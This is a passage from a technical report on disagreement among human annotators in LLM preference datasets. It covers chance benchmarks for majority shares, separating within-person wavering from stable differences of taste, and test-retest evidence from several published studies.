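Agreement of 75 percent gives κ = 0.5 and a = 0.5, while agreement of 60 percent gives a = 2. In practice, a researcher would choose the a that makes the whole set of counts most probable, and could then use it to set the prior for shrinking individual soft labels.

The fitted curve has a single hump, a single dip or no bend, so it cannot represent either dataset in the table. It predicts 2-to-2 votes on 14.1 percent of pairs, which is too few for the mixed dataset and too many for the 85/15 one. Anyone who fits the model should therefore check its predicted vote counts against the actual ones before trusting its estimate of how many pairs are contested.

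### Simulating the null hypothesis

Simulation is easier than using formulas when pairs have different numbers of votes, annotators may declare ties, or someone has filtered the data. A researcher keeps the number of votes and ties on every pair, replaces each vote for a winner with a coin flip, and applies the same processing that the real data went through. Repeating this a thousand times shows the range of agreement rates, majority shares or 2-to-2 counts that coin flips would produce. If the dataset's makers kept the three closest of five annotations, the simulation must also generate five and keep the closest three, because otherwise the filter's effect will look like real agreement.

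What the test can rule out depends on what it randomises. *SocialArena (2026)*, an evaluation of social intelligence in language models, compares its annotations with uniform guessing among four possible answers. All three annotators agreed on 39.18 percent of samples, where guessing would give 6.25 percent, and all three differed on 8.29 percent, where guessing would give 37.5 percent. This rules out uniform guessing, but shared habits could also raise agreement. If all three annotators favoured the same answer and gave it 73 percent of the time regardless of the sample, they would all agree on about 39 percent of samples. Shuffling each annotator's answers among the samples they judged would be a stricter comparison, because it keeps how often each annotator gives each answer and removes only the connection between answer and sample.

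### A coin-flip benchmark for published soft labels

For each of their datasets, Halpern and colleagues report the average majority share, which is the fraction of a pair's annotators who chose the more popular response. Chance alone pushes this figure well above one half. Four fair coins land 4 to 0 an eighth of the time, 3 to 1 half the time and 2 to 2 three eighths of the time, so the expected share is

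1/8 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.75 + 3/8 × 0.5 = 68.75%

With three coins it is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2/3, or 75 percent.

| Dataset | Average votes per pair | Reported majority share | Fair coins, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4.0 | 63% | 68.75% |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 | 74% | 75% with 3 votes, 68.75% with 4 or 5 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 7.56 | 84% | 66% with 7 votes, 64% with 8 |

At face value, MultiPref's annotators split more evenly than fair coin flips would. Independent votes from one population should not produce this, because the expected majority share rises as p* moves away from one half. Experts and crowdworkers who consistently opposed each other could produce it, but Jha found that the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2 percent of the pairs where each group was internally unanimous, which suggests their opposition was not that consistent.

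The treatment of ties is a likelier explanation. Halpern and colleagues left out tie votes, yet their appendix lists the possible fractions for MultiPref as 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If they had divided by the number of remaining votes, a pair with one tie would often yield two thirds, which is not on the list. A majority share of 0.25 is possible only if one annotator picked a winner, three declared a tie, and the count was still divided by four. The ties therefore seem to have stayed in the denominator, although the main text describes the share as at least 0.5 by definition.

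Whether ties are counted changes the benchmark a great deal. If 26 percent of votes are ties, scattered independently over the pairs, and the rest are fair coin flips, the average majority share is about 54 percent with ties in the denominator and 74.5 percent with ties removed. MultiPref's 63 percent is about nine points above chance when ties are included. The exact margin is uncertain, because real ties probably cluster on certain pairs and Halpern and colleagues dropped a tenth of the dataset. The positive kappa of 0.268 also suggests that the votes are not just coin flips. A beta-binomial model with the same rate of ties and a two-choice kappa of 0.268 predicts a majority share of about 59 percent.

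HelpSteer2's majority share of 74 percent is very close to the 73 percent or so that coin flips would give for a mixture of three-vote and five-vote pairs averaging 3.5 votes. But Zhang and colleagues' kappa of 0.389 is hard to reconcile with coin flipping, since a two-choice kappa of that size would imply a majority share of about 85 percent with three votes. Ties may again explain the gap, because an annotator who gives both responses the same score has not chosen a winner, and Halpern and colleagues don't describe how they handle such cases. The number of votes also depends on the answers, since extra annotators were added only after strong disagreement. The 74 percent is therefore poor evidence either way, and a proper test would have to start from the individual scores.

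The result for Reddit TL;DR is clearer. The number of votes varies by pair, but Halpern and colleagues kept only pairs with at least two, for which the fair-coin benchmark is at most 75 percent. The majority share of 84 percent is well above that, so annotators usually favoured the same summary on these pairs.

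## A divided population and undecided individuals can produce the same votes

The 84 percent majority share on Reddit TL;DR rules out random voting, but it does not show whether the annotators who voted against the majority would do so again. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the problem in which two annotators each check the same claims twice. On whether vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures, one annotator answers "true" both times and the other "false" both times. On whether Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, one answers "true" both times and the other answers "true" and then "false". Preference datasets usually contain only one round of answers. A researcher who had only the second round in this example would see one "true" and one "false" for each claim, and could not tell which split was a lasting disagreement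 and which was a momentary lapse by one annotator.

### Two sources of variance in a single vote

Let q be one person's own probability of choosing response A on a given pair. Someone who always prefers A has q = 1, someone who always prefers B has q = 0, and someone who wavers is in between. The population split p* is the average of q over everyone in the population. The variance of a single vote, p*(1 − p*), divides exactly into two parts:

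p*(1 − p*) = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q)

Here E is the average over people. The first term on the right is within-person variation, which is zero if everyone has a firm preference. The second is stable disagreement, which is zero if everyone has the same q. The identity holds because E[q(1 − q)] = p* − E[q²] and Var(q) = E[q²] − p*², and the E[q²] terms cancel in the sum.

With one vote per person, we can estimate only the sum, because a randomly chosen person votes for A with probability p* whatever mixture of firm and wavering people produces that probability. Recruiting more annotators makes the estimate of p*, and so of the left side of the equation, more precise, but does not show how the right side divides. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that if two populations have the same vote splits, any test using only anonymous votes will be wrong at least half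 the time for one of them.

Suppose the votes on a pair split 70/30 between A and B. This could happen because 70 percent of people always choose A and 30 percent always choose B, or because every person chooses A 70 percent of the time.

| | Decided population | Undecided population |
|---|---|---|
| Population split | 70% | 70% |
| Inter-annotator agreement | 58% | 58% |
| Test-retest agreement | 100% | 58% |
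| Within-person variation | 0 | 0.21 |
| Stable disagreement | 0.21 | 0 |

Inter-annotator agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 in both populations. In the undecided population, one annotator asked twice gives the same answer no more often than two different annotators do.

A 70/30 vote can occur even if nobody prefers B. If 40 percent of people always choose A and the other 60 percent see no difference but have to pick one, half of the indifferent group will choose A, bringing its total to 70 percent. Saravanan and colleagues show that 60 percent is the largest possible share of hidden ties in such a vote. A tie option, which MultiPref has, would reveal the indifferent people but not whether the remaining annotators hold firm preferences.

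### Asking the same people twice

Test-retest agreement is 1 − 2E[q(1 − q)], and inter-annotator agreement on the pair is 1 − 2p*(1 − p*). Subtracting one from the other leaves only stable disagreement:

test-retest agreement − inter-annotator agreement = 2Var(q)

Saravanan and colleagues derive the same result, with votes coded as +1 and −1. Dividing Var(q) by the total variance gives the stable share:

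stable share = (test-retest − inter-annotator) / (1 − inter-annotator)

If people repeat their answer 68 percent of the time on the 70/30 pair, the stable share is 10/42, or about 24 percent. The total variance is 0.21, of which 0.16 comes from variation within each person and 0.05 from stable disagreement between people. The formula has the same form as kappa, with differences between people in place of differences between pairs.

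Different populations can produce the same figures, so a stable share of 24 percent may not be the share of people with firm preferences. In one population, 24 percent of people have firm preferences, which divide 70/30, and everyone else chooses A 70 percent of the time. In another, half the people choose A about 92 percent of the time and the other half about 48 percent. A third answer from each person would distinguish the two, just as extra votes per pair helped to recover the distribution of splits.

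The calculation can also go wrong when there are few votes. A researcher might estimate inter-annotator agreement from the soft label, as p̂² + (1 − p̂)². With four votes on a 70/30 pair, this estimate averages 68.5 percent instead of 58, because a noisy soft label tends to look more one-sided than the population. The error would erase the gap between 58 and 68 percent and leave no sign of stable disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues give a correction for this bias. Counting how often different annotators agree also avoids the bias.

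All of this assumes that a person's second answer is an independent draw with the same q, which fails if people remember their first answer and repeat it. If 24 percent of the undecided population did so, test-retest agreement would be 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.58, or 68 percent, the same figure as before but with no stable disagreement. A mood that lasts through one sitting has a similar effect. Waiting longer between the two answers reduces both problems, but gives people time to change their minds, which makes stable disagreement look smaller than it was.

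Even perfectly consistent answers on a retest cannot show that a lasting difference between annotators is one of taste, because they may be interpreting the criterion differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently, and so will one who always reads it as "emotionally supportive".

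### What annotator identities add

Researchers can learn something about stable preferences without repeating a comparison if they know which votes came from the same person. Suppose two prompts each have a long and a short response, and 70 percent of people choose the long one on each prompt. In the undecided population, the two choices are independent, so 49 percent of people choose the long response both times. If instead 70 percent of people always prefer the longer response, 70 percent choose it both times. The excess over 49 percent is the covariance of q between the two pairs. If 54 percent chose the long response both times, the covariance would be 0.05. Since a covariance cannot exceed the larger of the two variances, stable disagreement would account for at least 24 percent of the variance in votes on at least one pair.

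*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into an estimation method. The paper proves that a broad class of standard methods cannot reliably estimate how far people differ in the value they place on two responses if the votes are anonymous. Linking each judgment to one other judgment by the same person is enough to make reliable estimation possible. The researchers train a model on these linked judgments to predict the chance that one person chooses a particular response in both pairs. They then enter the same pair twice to estimate the result of a retest without running one. The estimate depends on the model extrapolating correctly from different pairs to identical ones, which is easier in their simulation, where prompts and responses are numbers from 1 to 40, than it would be with real text.

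The method also needs annotators whose work overlaps. If 200 annotators each judge 200 randomly assigned pairs, with four votes on each of 10,000 pairs, any two pairs share only 0.08 annotators on average. A researcher would therefore have to pool pairs by some feature, such as which response is longer. If every annotator had the same 70 percent chance of choosing the longer response, about 95 percent of them would choose it on between 64 and 76 percent of their pairs. Someone who chose it on only 40 percent would almost certainly differ from the rest. PRISM identifies its participants, but each judged replies to their own prompts, so differences between people are hard to separate from differences between prompts.

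Finding no correlation is weaker evidence than finding one, because people may have firm tastes that apply to only one prompt or concern a feature the researcher did not measure. Correlations can also come from habits unrelated to the content. An annotator who tends to pick the second response will appear to like long answers if the long answers usually come second, so the order has to be randomized for each annotator.

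### Different populations with the same pairwise splits

Even if everyone's preferences are fixed, anonymous votes leave much about a population unknown. Suppose half of the people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half rank them C, B, A. All three pairs split 50/50. The pairs would also split 50/50 if half of the people ranked the responses B, A, C and the other half ranked them C, A, B. B is nobody's favourite in the first population but is the favourite of half the people in the second.

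Any blend of these two populations gives the same splits, so infinitely many populations could have produced them. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this and aim only for a set of reward models that matches the splits. The models need not correspond to real groups of people. They also note that one cannot tell from pairwise votes how many people would rank a given response first. To find that out, annotators would have to rank several responses or pick the best one, as they do in Community Alignment.

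Economists have studied the same problem for decades. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) explains that a theory of random choice can describe either one person whose preferences vary or a population whose members differ. It credits Fishburn (1998) with showing that different distributions of preferences can produce identical choices. One remedy is to assume that people can have only certain kinds of preferences. Suppose A, B and C are short, medium and long responses, and everyone has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is from that ideal. Then anyone who prefers short to medium must like short best, and anyone who prefers long to medium must like long best. If every pair splits 50/50, half the population favours short, half favours long, and nobody favours medium. Only one population fits the votes under this assumption, but the splits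 alone cannot confirm that the assumption is true.

Recording which annotator cast each vote can also distinguish the two populations. In the population divided between the rankings A > B > C and C > B > A, everyone who chooses A over B also chooses B over C. In the other population, everyone who chooses A over B chooses C over B. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) similarly argues that, for choices between lotteries, the joint distribution of choices from a few menus is enough to identify the distribution of preferences if those preferences are suitably restricted.

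Votes also don't record how strong people's preferences are. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the low-income minority badly needs the information. Suppose 80% of users are high-income and each loses one unit of benefit from seeing it. If each low-income student gains ten units, showing the information raises the average benefit by 1.2 units. If each gains only two, the average falls by 0.4. The votes are the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot, in general, show which response has the higher average value, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous model of how values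 turn into votes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a vote but is not an input to the reward model. This includes both an annotator's identity and a lapse in that annotator's judgment, and their mathematics does not distinguish between them. They train reward models that give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. A wide distribution indicates that hidden context affected the votes, but the cause could be lasting disagreement between annotators or wavering by individual annotators. The width also has no fixed scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every average score and every standard deviation leaves the predicted votes unchanged. They fix the scale by adding two labels per response, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and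 one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. These labels do not separate wavering from disagreement either.

### When a weak preference is enough

A person who chooses A 70 percent of the time arguably has a real but weak preference for A. On this view, the 30 percent of votes for B in the undecided population show how weak the preference is and should not be removed as errors. Ghafouri and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of preference data, accept that training on such votes can be defensible. Someone may sensibly give more weight to brevity on one occasion and to detail on another. For some purposes, the distinction between the two populations doesn't matter. If a developer wants to predict how a new group will vote, or has to give everyone the same response and wants the one most people would choose, p* is the right quantity for both populations.

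Ghafouri and colleagues identify two cases that this defence does not cover. People sometimes answer without a preference because the task requires an answer, and sometimes their choices follow the wording or the order of presentation. If everyone picked whichever response appeared first, and A appeared first for 70 percent of annotators, the vote would split 70/30 although nobody preferred either response. Repeating the question in the same order would produce perfect test-retest agreement, which would look like stable disagreement. A good retest therefore also swaps the responses. Response times may help measure how strong a preference is. *Time will tell* (2018) shows that they can provide information that would require stronger assumptions to infer from choice frequencies alone.

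The distinction matters most when a system can give different people different responses. In the decided population, a system that learned each user's taste could give everyone the response they would choose, while giving everyone A would match only 70 percent of users' choices. In the undecided population, giving everyone A is already the best policy, so personalisation would not help. If test-retest agreement were 68 percent, the benefit of knowing every user's q would depend on how q was distributed. The success rate would rise from 70 to about 77 percent if a quarter of people had firm preferences, but only to about 72 percent if q were 0.92 for half the population and 0.48 for the other half.

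If tastes carry over from one request to the next, a policy of always giving A means that the same 30 percent of the decided population get the response they like less every time. In the undecided population, the same policy gives everyone the response they usually prefer.

Saravanan and colleagues simulated a developer who must decide, for each pair, whether to average out the disagreement as noise, personalise the response, or ask for more information because many people have no clear preference. With anonymous votes alone, the developer's decisions were close to chance. Repeated questions let the developer identify the pairs that called for personalisation, but not distinguish noise from hidden ties. The developer could reliably make all three decisions only when people could also declare a tie.

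## How consistently people repeat their own judgments

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people's answers barely predicted their answers to the same questions months later. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but to answer anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues give a likely example from PRISM, where participants score chatbot replies from 1 to 100. One participant wrote "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and gave this same exchange scores of 10, 50 and 100.

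Judgments can also change because people often have no ready-made preference and construct one when asked, using whichever considerations come to mind, as the psychologist Paul Slovic described in 1995. Some choose option A over option B but then give B the higher score on a numerical scale. In PRISM, one participant scored the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model once at 87 and once at 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the participant may have cared about both qualities but thought of only one each time.

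Both mechanisms add to within-person variation, which repeated judgments can measure.

### Different scores for similar items

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for similar prompts that the same person had happened to judge. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where identical texts score 1. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, whose harm ratings run from 0 to 100. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the rating changes within a person. By this rule, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7 percent) were inconsistent.

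They also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of pairs. This median and the pooled rate seem to come from different sets of pairs, although a median can also exceed a pooled rate from the same pairs if a few people contribute many consistent ones. An appendix gives a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, of which 54.9 percent were inconsistent. PRISM has 8,011 opening prompts with up to four answers each, which would produce at most about 48,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt. Each pair in the larger pool is therefore probably, in most cases, two scores that one person gave to different answers to the same prompt.

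Those scores ought to differ. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that PRISM participants gave an average of 81.7 to the responses they chose and 54.1 to the rest. Someone who scores a good answer 28 points above a poor one is expressing a preference, so the 56.4 percent does not measure how often people contradict themselves. The average difference of 23.7 points that Ghafouri and colleagues report for PRISM does not measure inconsistency either. If the 547 consistent pairs differed by 7 points on average, the 136 inconsistent ones would have to differ by about 91 to produce that average.

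The PluriHarms count also includes legitimate differences. Its 673 pairs of ratings come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues consider only three of those prompt pairs equivalent. In one of the other four, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Ghafouri and colleagues expected raters to find the second more harmful, and the average ratings were 28 and 51. Across the four pairs, people rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases. These cases are among the 240 inconsistencies in the prevalence figure, although a careful rater should give such ratings.

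### Forty-four repeated exchanges in PRISM

Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, only 65 had identical responses as well as identical prompts. In 44 of those, the responses also came from the same model, and the two scores differed by 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these 44 cases into four groups.

| Category | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A correct answer about burying a geocache, scored 89 and 15 |
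| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | The answer about Kanye West, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that only repeats the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The table includes only cases that differed by at least 15 points. The 57 percent is therefore a share of large inconsistencies and can't be used to estimate how many PRISM ratings overall are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They thought this implausible for greetings and thanks, so they unsurprisingly classified all 18 cases with such generic content as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

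Some of the repeated scores probably came from the same screen, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as coming from different occasions. Kirk and colleagues explain that after the opening turn, PRISM showed two replies from the same model, which could be identical. In one of the 44 cases, the participant thanked the chatbot for its advice and received a reply about investing money. The participant is unlikely to have sent that message in two conversations and received the same reply both times. A participant who saw two identical replies and had to pick one to continue might have scored the other lower just to mark the choice.

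Kirk and colleagues had already examined a different set of repeats, also 44 cases, in which several models returned identical text to one person's prompt. They did not select these cases for inconsistency, and the differences between a person's scores are much smaller, with a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8. In 40 exchanges that at least two people had scored, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 35.4 points. One participant gave 97, 93 and 97 to three copies of a greeting that eight people scored from 21 to 100.

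Squared differences can be compared with variances. The means and standard deviations that Kirk and colleagues report imply an average squared difference of about 120 within a person and 2,260 between people, a ratio of about 5 percent. But each participant received the identical replies at the same time, so this ratio leaves out almost all change in a person's judgments over time.

### The same request in different words

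PluriHarms includes three pairs of equivalent prompts, which test whether wording alone changes a judgment. The two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 70.8 percent of 281 comparisons, by 16 to 30 points in 12.5 percent, and by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent. The rater with the most extreme difference gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

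Differences of more than 30 points were rare for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs (5 percent) but common for the reactor prompts (24 percent) and for two questions about finding weaknesses in an app (22 percent). The reactor result partly reflects a shared reaction to the wording, because the average rating fell from 80 to 65 between the two versions. A single researcher judged the versions equivalent, but they may not be if most people find one worse. The app questions are better evidence that individuals' ratings are unstable. Their averages were almost the same, 48 and 49, so the people whose ratings changed by more than 30 points must have moved in both directions.

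On the four non-equivalent pairs, 7.9 percent of comparisons went the wrong way by more than 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these comparisons as non-attitudes, though they allow that a rater might have unusual values.

### Inconsistent raters and lenient raters

Their strongest claim is that inconsistency biases the results. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

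inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many of the person's ratings drawn at random

A ratio of 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across random prompts. People below the median ratio rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than people above it did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments are systematically more permissive.

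But the ratio can be high even if nobody rates the same prompt twice. Li and colleagues wrote the PluriHarms prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, and the intended harm levels correlated at 0.59 with human ratings. Someone who rates five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in order of severity, has a high variance within the theme, while someone who rates all five 95 has none. The first person may be the more careful rater but would count as less consistent by this ratio, and the second person's average is much higher. The gap of 13 points could therefore arise even if everyone would rate the same prompt the same way each time.

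The variation in the ratio supports this reading. Ghafouri and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which differences between themes account for about half of the unexplained variance and differences between people for about 11 percent. One would expect this if the ratio depends mainly on how much the prompts within a theme differ.

To see whether inconsistency affects majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and recorded whether most of them scored a prompt above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published claim that filtering flips 18.6 percent of verdicts appears to come from adding these two counts to get 28. Filtering out the less consistent half would flip only the 17, or 11.3 percent.

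Some majority verdicts would flip whichever raters were removed, and Ghafouri and colleagues report no comparison with removing raters at random. For a rough estimate, suppose the share of the 100 raters who score a prompt above 50 is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the 150 prompts. A random half of the raters would then reverse about 6 of the 150 majorities, so the two halves together would reverse about 12. If twice as many prompts lay near an even split, which is plausible in a dataset built around borderline cases, the total would be about 24, close to the observed 28. Any reversals beyond those expected from random removal could come from separating strict raters from lenient ones, in which case the filter would be removing a lasting difference of opinion rather than noise.

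### Objections and replies

One objection that Ghafouri and colleagues answer is that a statistical model with extra terms for each annotator could account for the inconsistency. They reply that the categories need different remedies, because a non-attitude should be excluded while a constructed preference still carries some information. They add that the errors tend towards permissiveness, which is hard for a standard noise model to handle. The first reply is persuasive regardless of the figures, but the second depends on the inconsistency ratio.

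Ghafouri and colleagues also reject the objection that inconsistencies average out in large datasets, because averaging cannot remove an effect that pushes many people the same way. The reactor prompts do show such an effect. They also report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items. Inattention is therefore an incomplete explanation, though their four measurement artifacts suggest that it plays some part.

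Ghafouri and colleagues accept that full retesting is expensive, but argue that repeating 5 to 8 percent of items, with at least 20 others in between, would catch the worst problems. They also argue that safety training and personalisation still depend on human preferences, though some researchers expect these to matter less as AI models learn from automatically checkable tasks. They acknowledge that there is still little evidence on how common these problems are and how much they harm trained models.

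### When scores shift but choices hold

Both datasets record scores, whereas a soft label usually comes from choices between two responses. Someone might score two responses 80 and 60 on Monday, then 60 and 40 on Friday. Both scores fell by 20 points, but the person still prefers the first response.

Variation in scores is more likely to change a person's choice if each score varies independently. Suppose the variation follows a normal distribution, and two scores that one person gives the same response differ by 16 points on average, about as much as in PluriHarms. If the person scores one response 28 points above another on average, the typical gap between chosen and rejected replies in PRISM, the better-liked response would still get the lower score about 9 percent of the time. With a gap of 5 points, this would happen about 40 percent of the time. Unstable scores should therefore matter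 most for closely matched pairs, on which annotators are also most likely to disagree.

### Repeating the same choice

In a direct retest, people judge the same two responses again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one from a study of chatbots that remember their users. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal details and one without. They could rate one answer much better or slightly better, or the two about the same. Ten people judged 75 pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices.

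| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 77% |

The intervals treat the 75 repeats as independent, although each person contributed seven or eight. If repeats by the same person are correlated at 0.1, the 75 carry about as much information as 45 independent ones, and the overall interval widens to 53 to 80 percent. Strong preferences seem more stable than slight ones, as one would expect, but the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 22 points, so ten people are too few to establish it. The researchers nevertheless tested their reward models only on pairs in which people had called one option much better.

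The 68 percent figure also understates how often people would repeat a forced choice. All 75 first answers favoured one response, so anyone who said "about the same" the second time counted as inconsistent. Ties made up 18 percent of the study's main judgments. If they were as common among the 75 second answers, they would account for 13 or 14 of the 24 failures to repeat, and the other 10 or 11 would be reversals. If those ties had instead been forced choices, split evenly between the two responses, test-retest agreement would have been about 77 percent. However, the researchers selected pairs with substantial differences, which may be easier to judge consistently than the average pair in a preference dataset.

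Larger retests exist for moral choices. In the two experiments in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), 30 and 82 people chose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Some scenarios recurred in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) showed six scenarios twice in every session. This design is useful because a change within one session is more likely to be a slip or indecision, while a change that appears only between sessions may be a new opinion. However, each patient was described by a short list of features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependants, so repetition rates for these choices may not carry over to long chatbot responses.

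People look much more consistent in a study by Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Eight annotators rated the similarity of pairs of chatbot responses on a five-point scale. Each annotator saw three pairs again, at least 12 items later and with the responses swapped. They repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and their ratings never changed by more than one point. Different annotators were two or more points apart in 16 to 22 percent of comparisons.

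The study favours consistency because people repeated their judgments within the same session, when they may have remembered their answers, and because how similar two things are is a more definite question than which response someone would rather receive. Even a one-point change, which is small on a five-point scale, could turn a slight preference into a tie for an annotator near the middle of a preference scale.

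### How much disagreement wavering could explain

For pairwise votes, within-person variation accounts for whatever the stable share leaves over:

within-person share = (1 − test-retest agreement) / (1 − inter-annotator agreement)

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides only the test-retest rate, 77 percent, because each participant judged answers to their own questions. The rate of agreement between people has to come from another dataset. Using the 72 percent agreement in the Reddit summarisation project gives a within-person share of 82 percent. MultiPref's kappa of 0.268, treated as if it came from two-way choices, implies agreement of about 63 percent, which lowers the share to 63 percent. Sampling error in the 75 repeats alone widens the possible share to between just over a third and all of the disagreement.

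*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measured how much people agreed with themselves and with one another on the same task, though the task was labelling texts, not stating preferences. People identified techniques of social influence in texts and later labelled some of the texts again. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 between a person's own two rounds and about 0.32 between people. Since alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, people disagreed with themselves about 82 percent as much as with one another. Some of the change between rounds may be learning, because people had gained experience by the second round.

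| Source | Judgment repeated | Time between judgments | Estimated within-person share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Score for an identical reply | Almost none | About 5% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Similarity of two responses | Same session | Below 40% |
| *How Annotation Trains Annotators* | Labels for influence techniques | Separate annotation rounds | About 82% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Choice between two responses | Three days | 63% to 82% |

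The figure for Qiu and colleagues is an upper limit, calculated by counting only differences of two or more points between annotators. The share rises with the time between judgments, but the tasks differ too, so time may not be the cause.

For choices between chatbot responses, the best current estimate is that between half and four fifths of the disagreement comes from individuals judging the same comparison differently on different occasions, though the evidence would also fit a third or nearly all of it. The rest includes differences in taste and values, and consistent differences in how people interpret a criterion. If the estimate is right, an annotator who disagrees with three others would often agree with them when asked again.

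## Separating mistakes and ambiguity from differences of taste

Annotators can still disagree after a retest without having different tastes. They may be consistently mistaken, or may consistently answer a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) follows an older scheme that traces disagreement to three causes: the text, the guidelines or the annotators. For preference data it also matters whether the annotators made mistakes or had different tastes, so the third cause splits into two, making four in all.

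A vote is a mistake if it rests on a misreading or a false belief and the annotator would withdraw it on learning this. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an annotator who read that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each and concluded that they can cost as much as $5. The same annotator later rejected this reasoning.

An ambiguous item has more than one reasonable reading. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed over responses to "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a request to imitate a type of database. One response describes itself as a server, the other shows the server's command prompt and asks what to do next, and the user might have wanted either.

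Annotators can also interpret a criterion differently. Suppose a user has lost a job, and one response lists benefits to apply for while the other offers sympathy. Two annotators may agree about what each response does but prefer different ones, because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other, emotionally supportive.

The last cause is a difference of taste or values. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a request for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Both responses do what the user asked, and the choice depends on which invented words the annotator enjoys more.

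### Consistent answers to different questions

When raters interpret a criterion differently, psychologists call it a failure of measurement invariance, which *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes as the requirement that an instrument "function the same way across raters and items". Someone who always reads "helpful" the same way will pass every retest, so disagreement caused by different readings counts as stable. But everyone might have chosen the same response if the instruction had asked for the more informative one.

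Some mistakes also recur on a retest. In the vitamin D example from Chew and colleagues, one annotator gives the wrong answer both times because they lack medical knowledge. When a prompt is ambiguous, a person's answer may stay the same or change, depending on whether they always read the prompt the same way or notice different readings on different days.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other ways to find criteria that annotators interpret differently. One is differential item functioning analysis, which compares people who answer most questions alike and looks for a question that one group answers differently. Another is to interview annotators about what they took the criterion to mean.

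Researchers can also ask annotators about separate qualities before asking for an overall verdict. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) describes annotators who had to assign a single label to sentences such as "This runs 10× faster and feels intuitive." They could agree that the sentence appeals to both performance and perceived quality but choose different labels, because they had no rule for which appeal took priority. Similarly, if two annotators agree that one response is more informative and the other more supportive but disagree about which is better, they are weighing the two qualities differently, not misreading the responses.

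Ghafouri and colleagues argue that personalisation may be appropriate when people's values differ, but that the question should be improved when people interpret its criteria differently. These two causes of disagreement can be hard to separate, because a person who wants support from a chatbot may read "helpful" as "supportive" for that reason. Asking "Which response would you rather receive?" would avoid the word "helpful". If people still disagreed, a difference of taste would be a more likely explanation.

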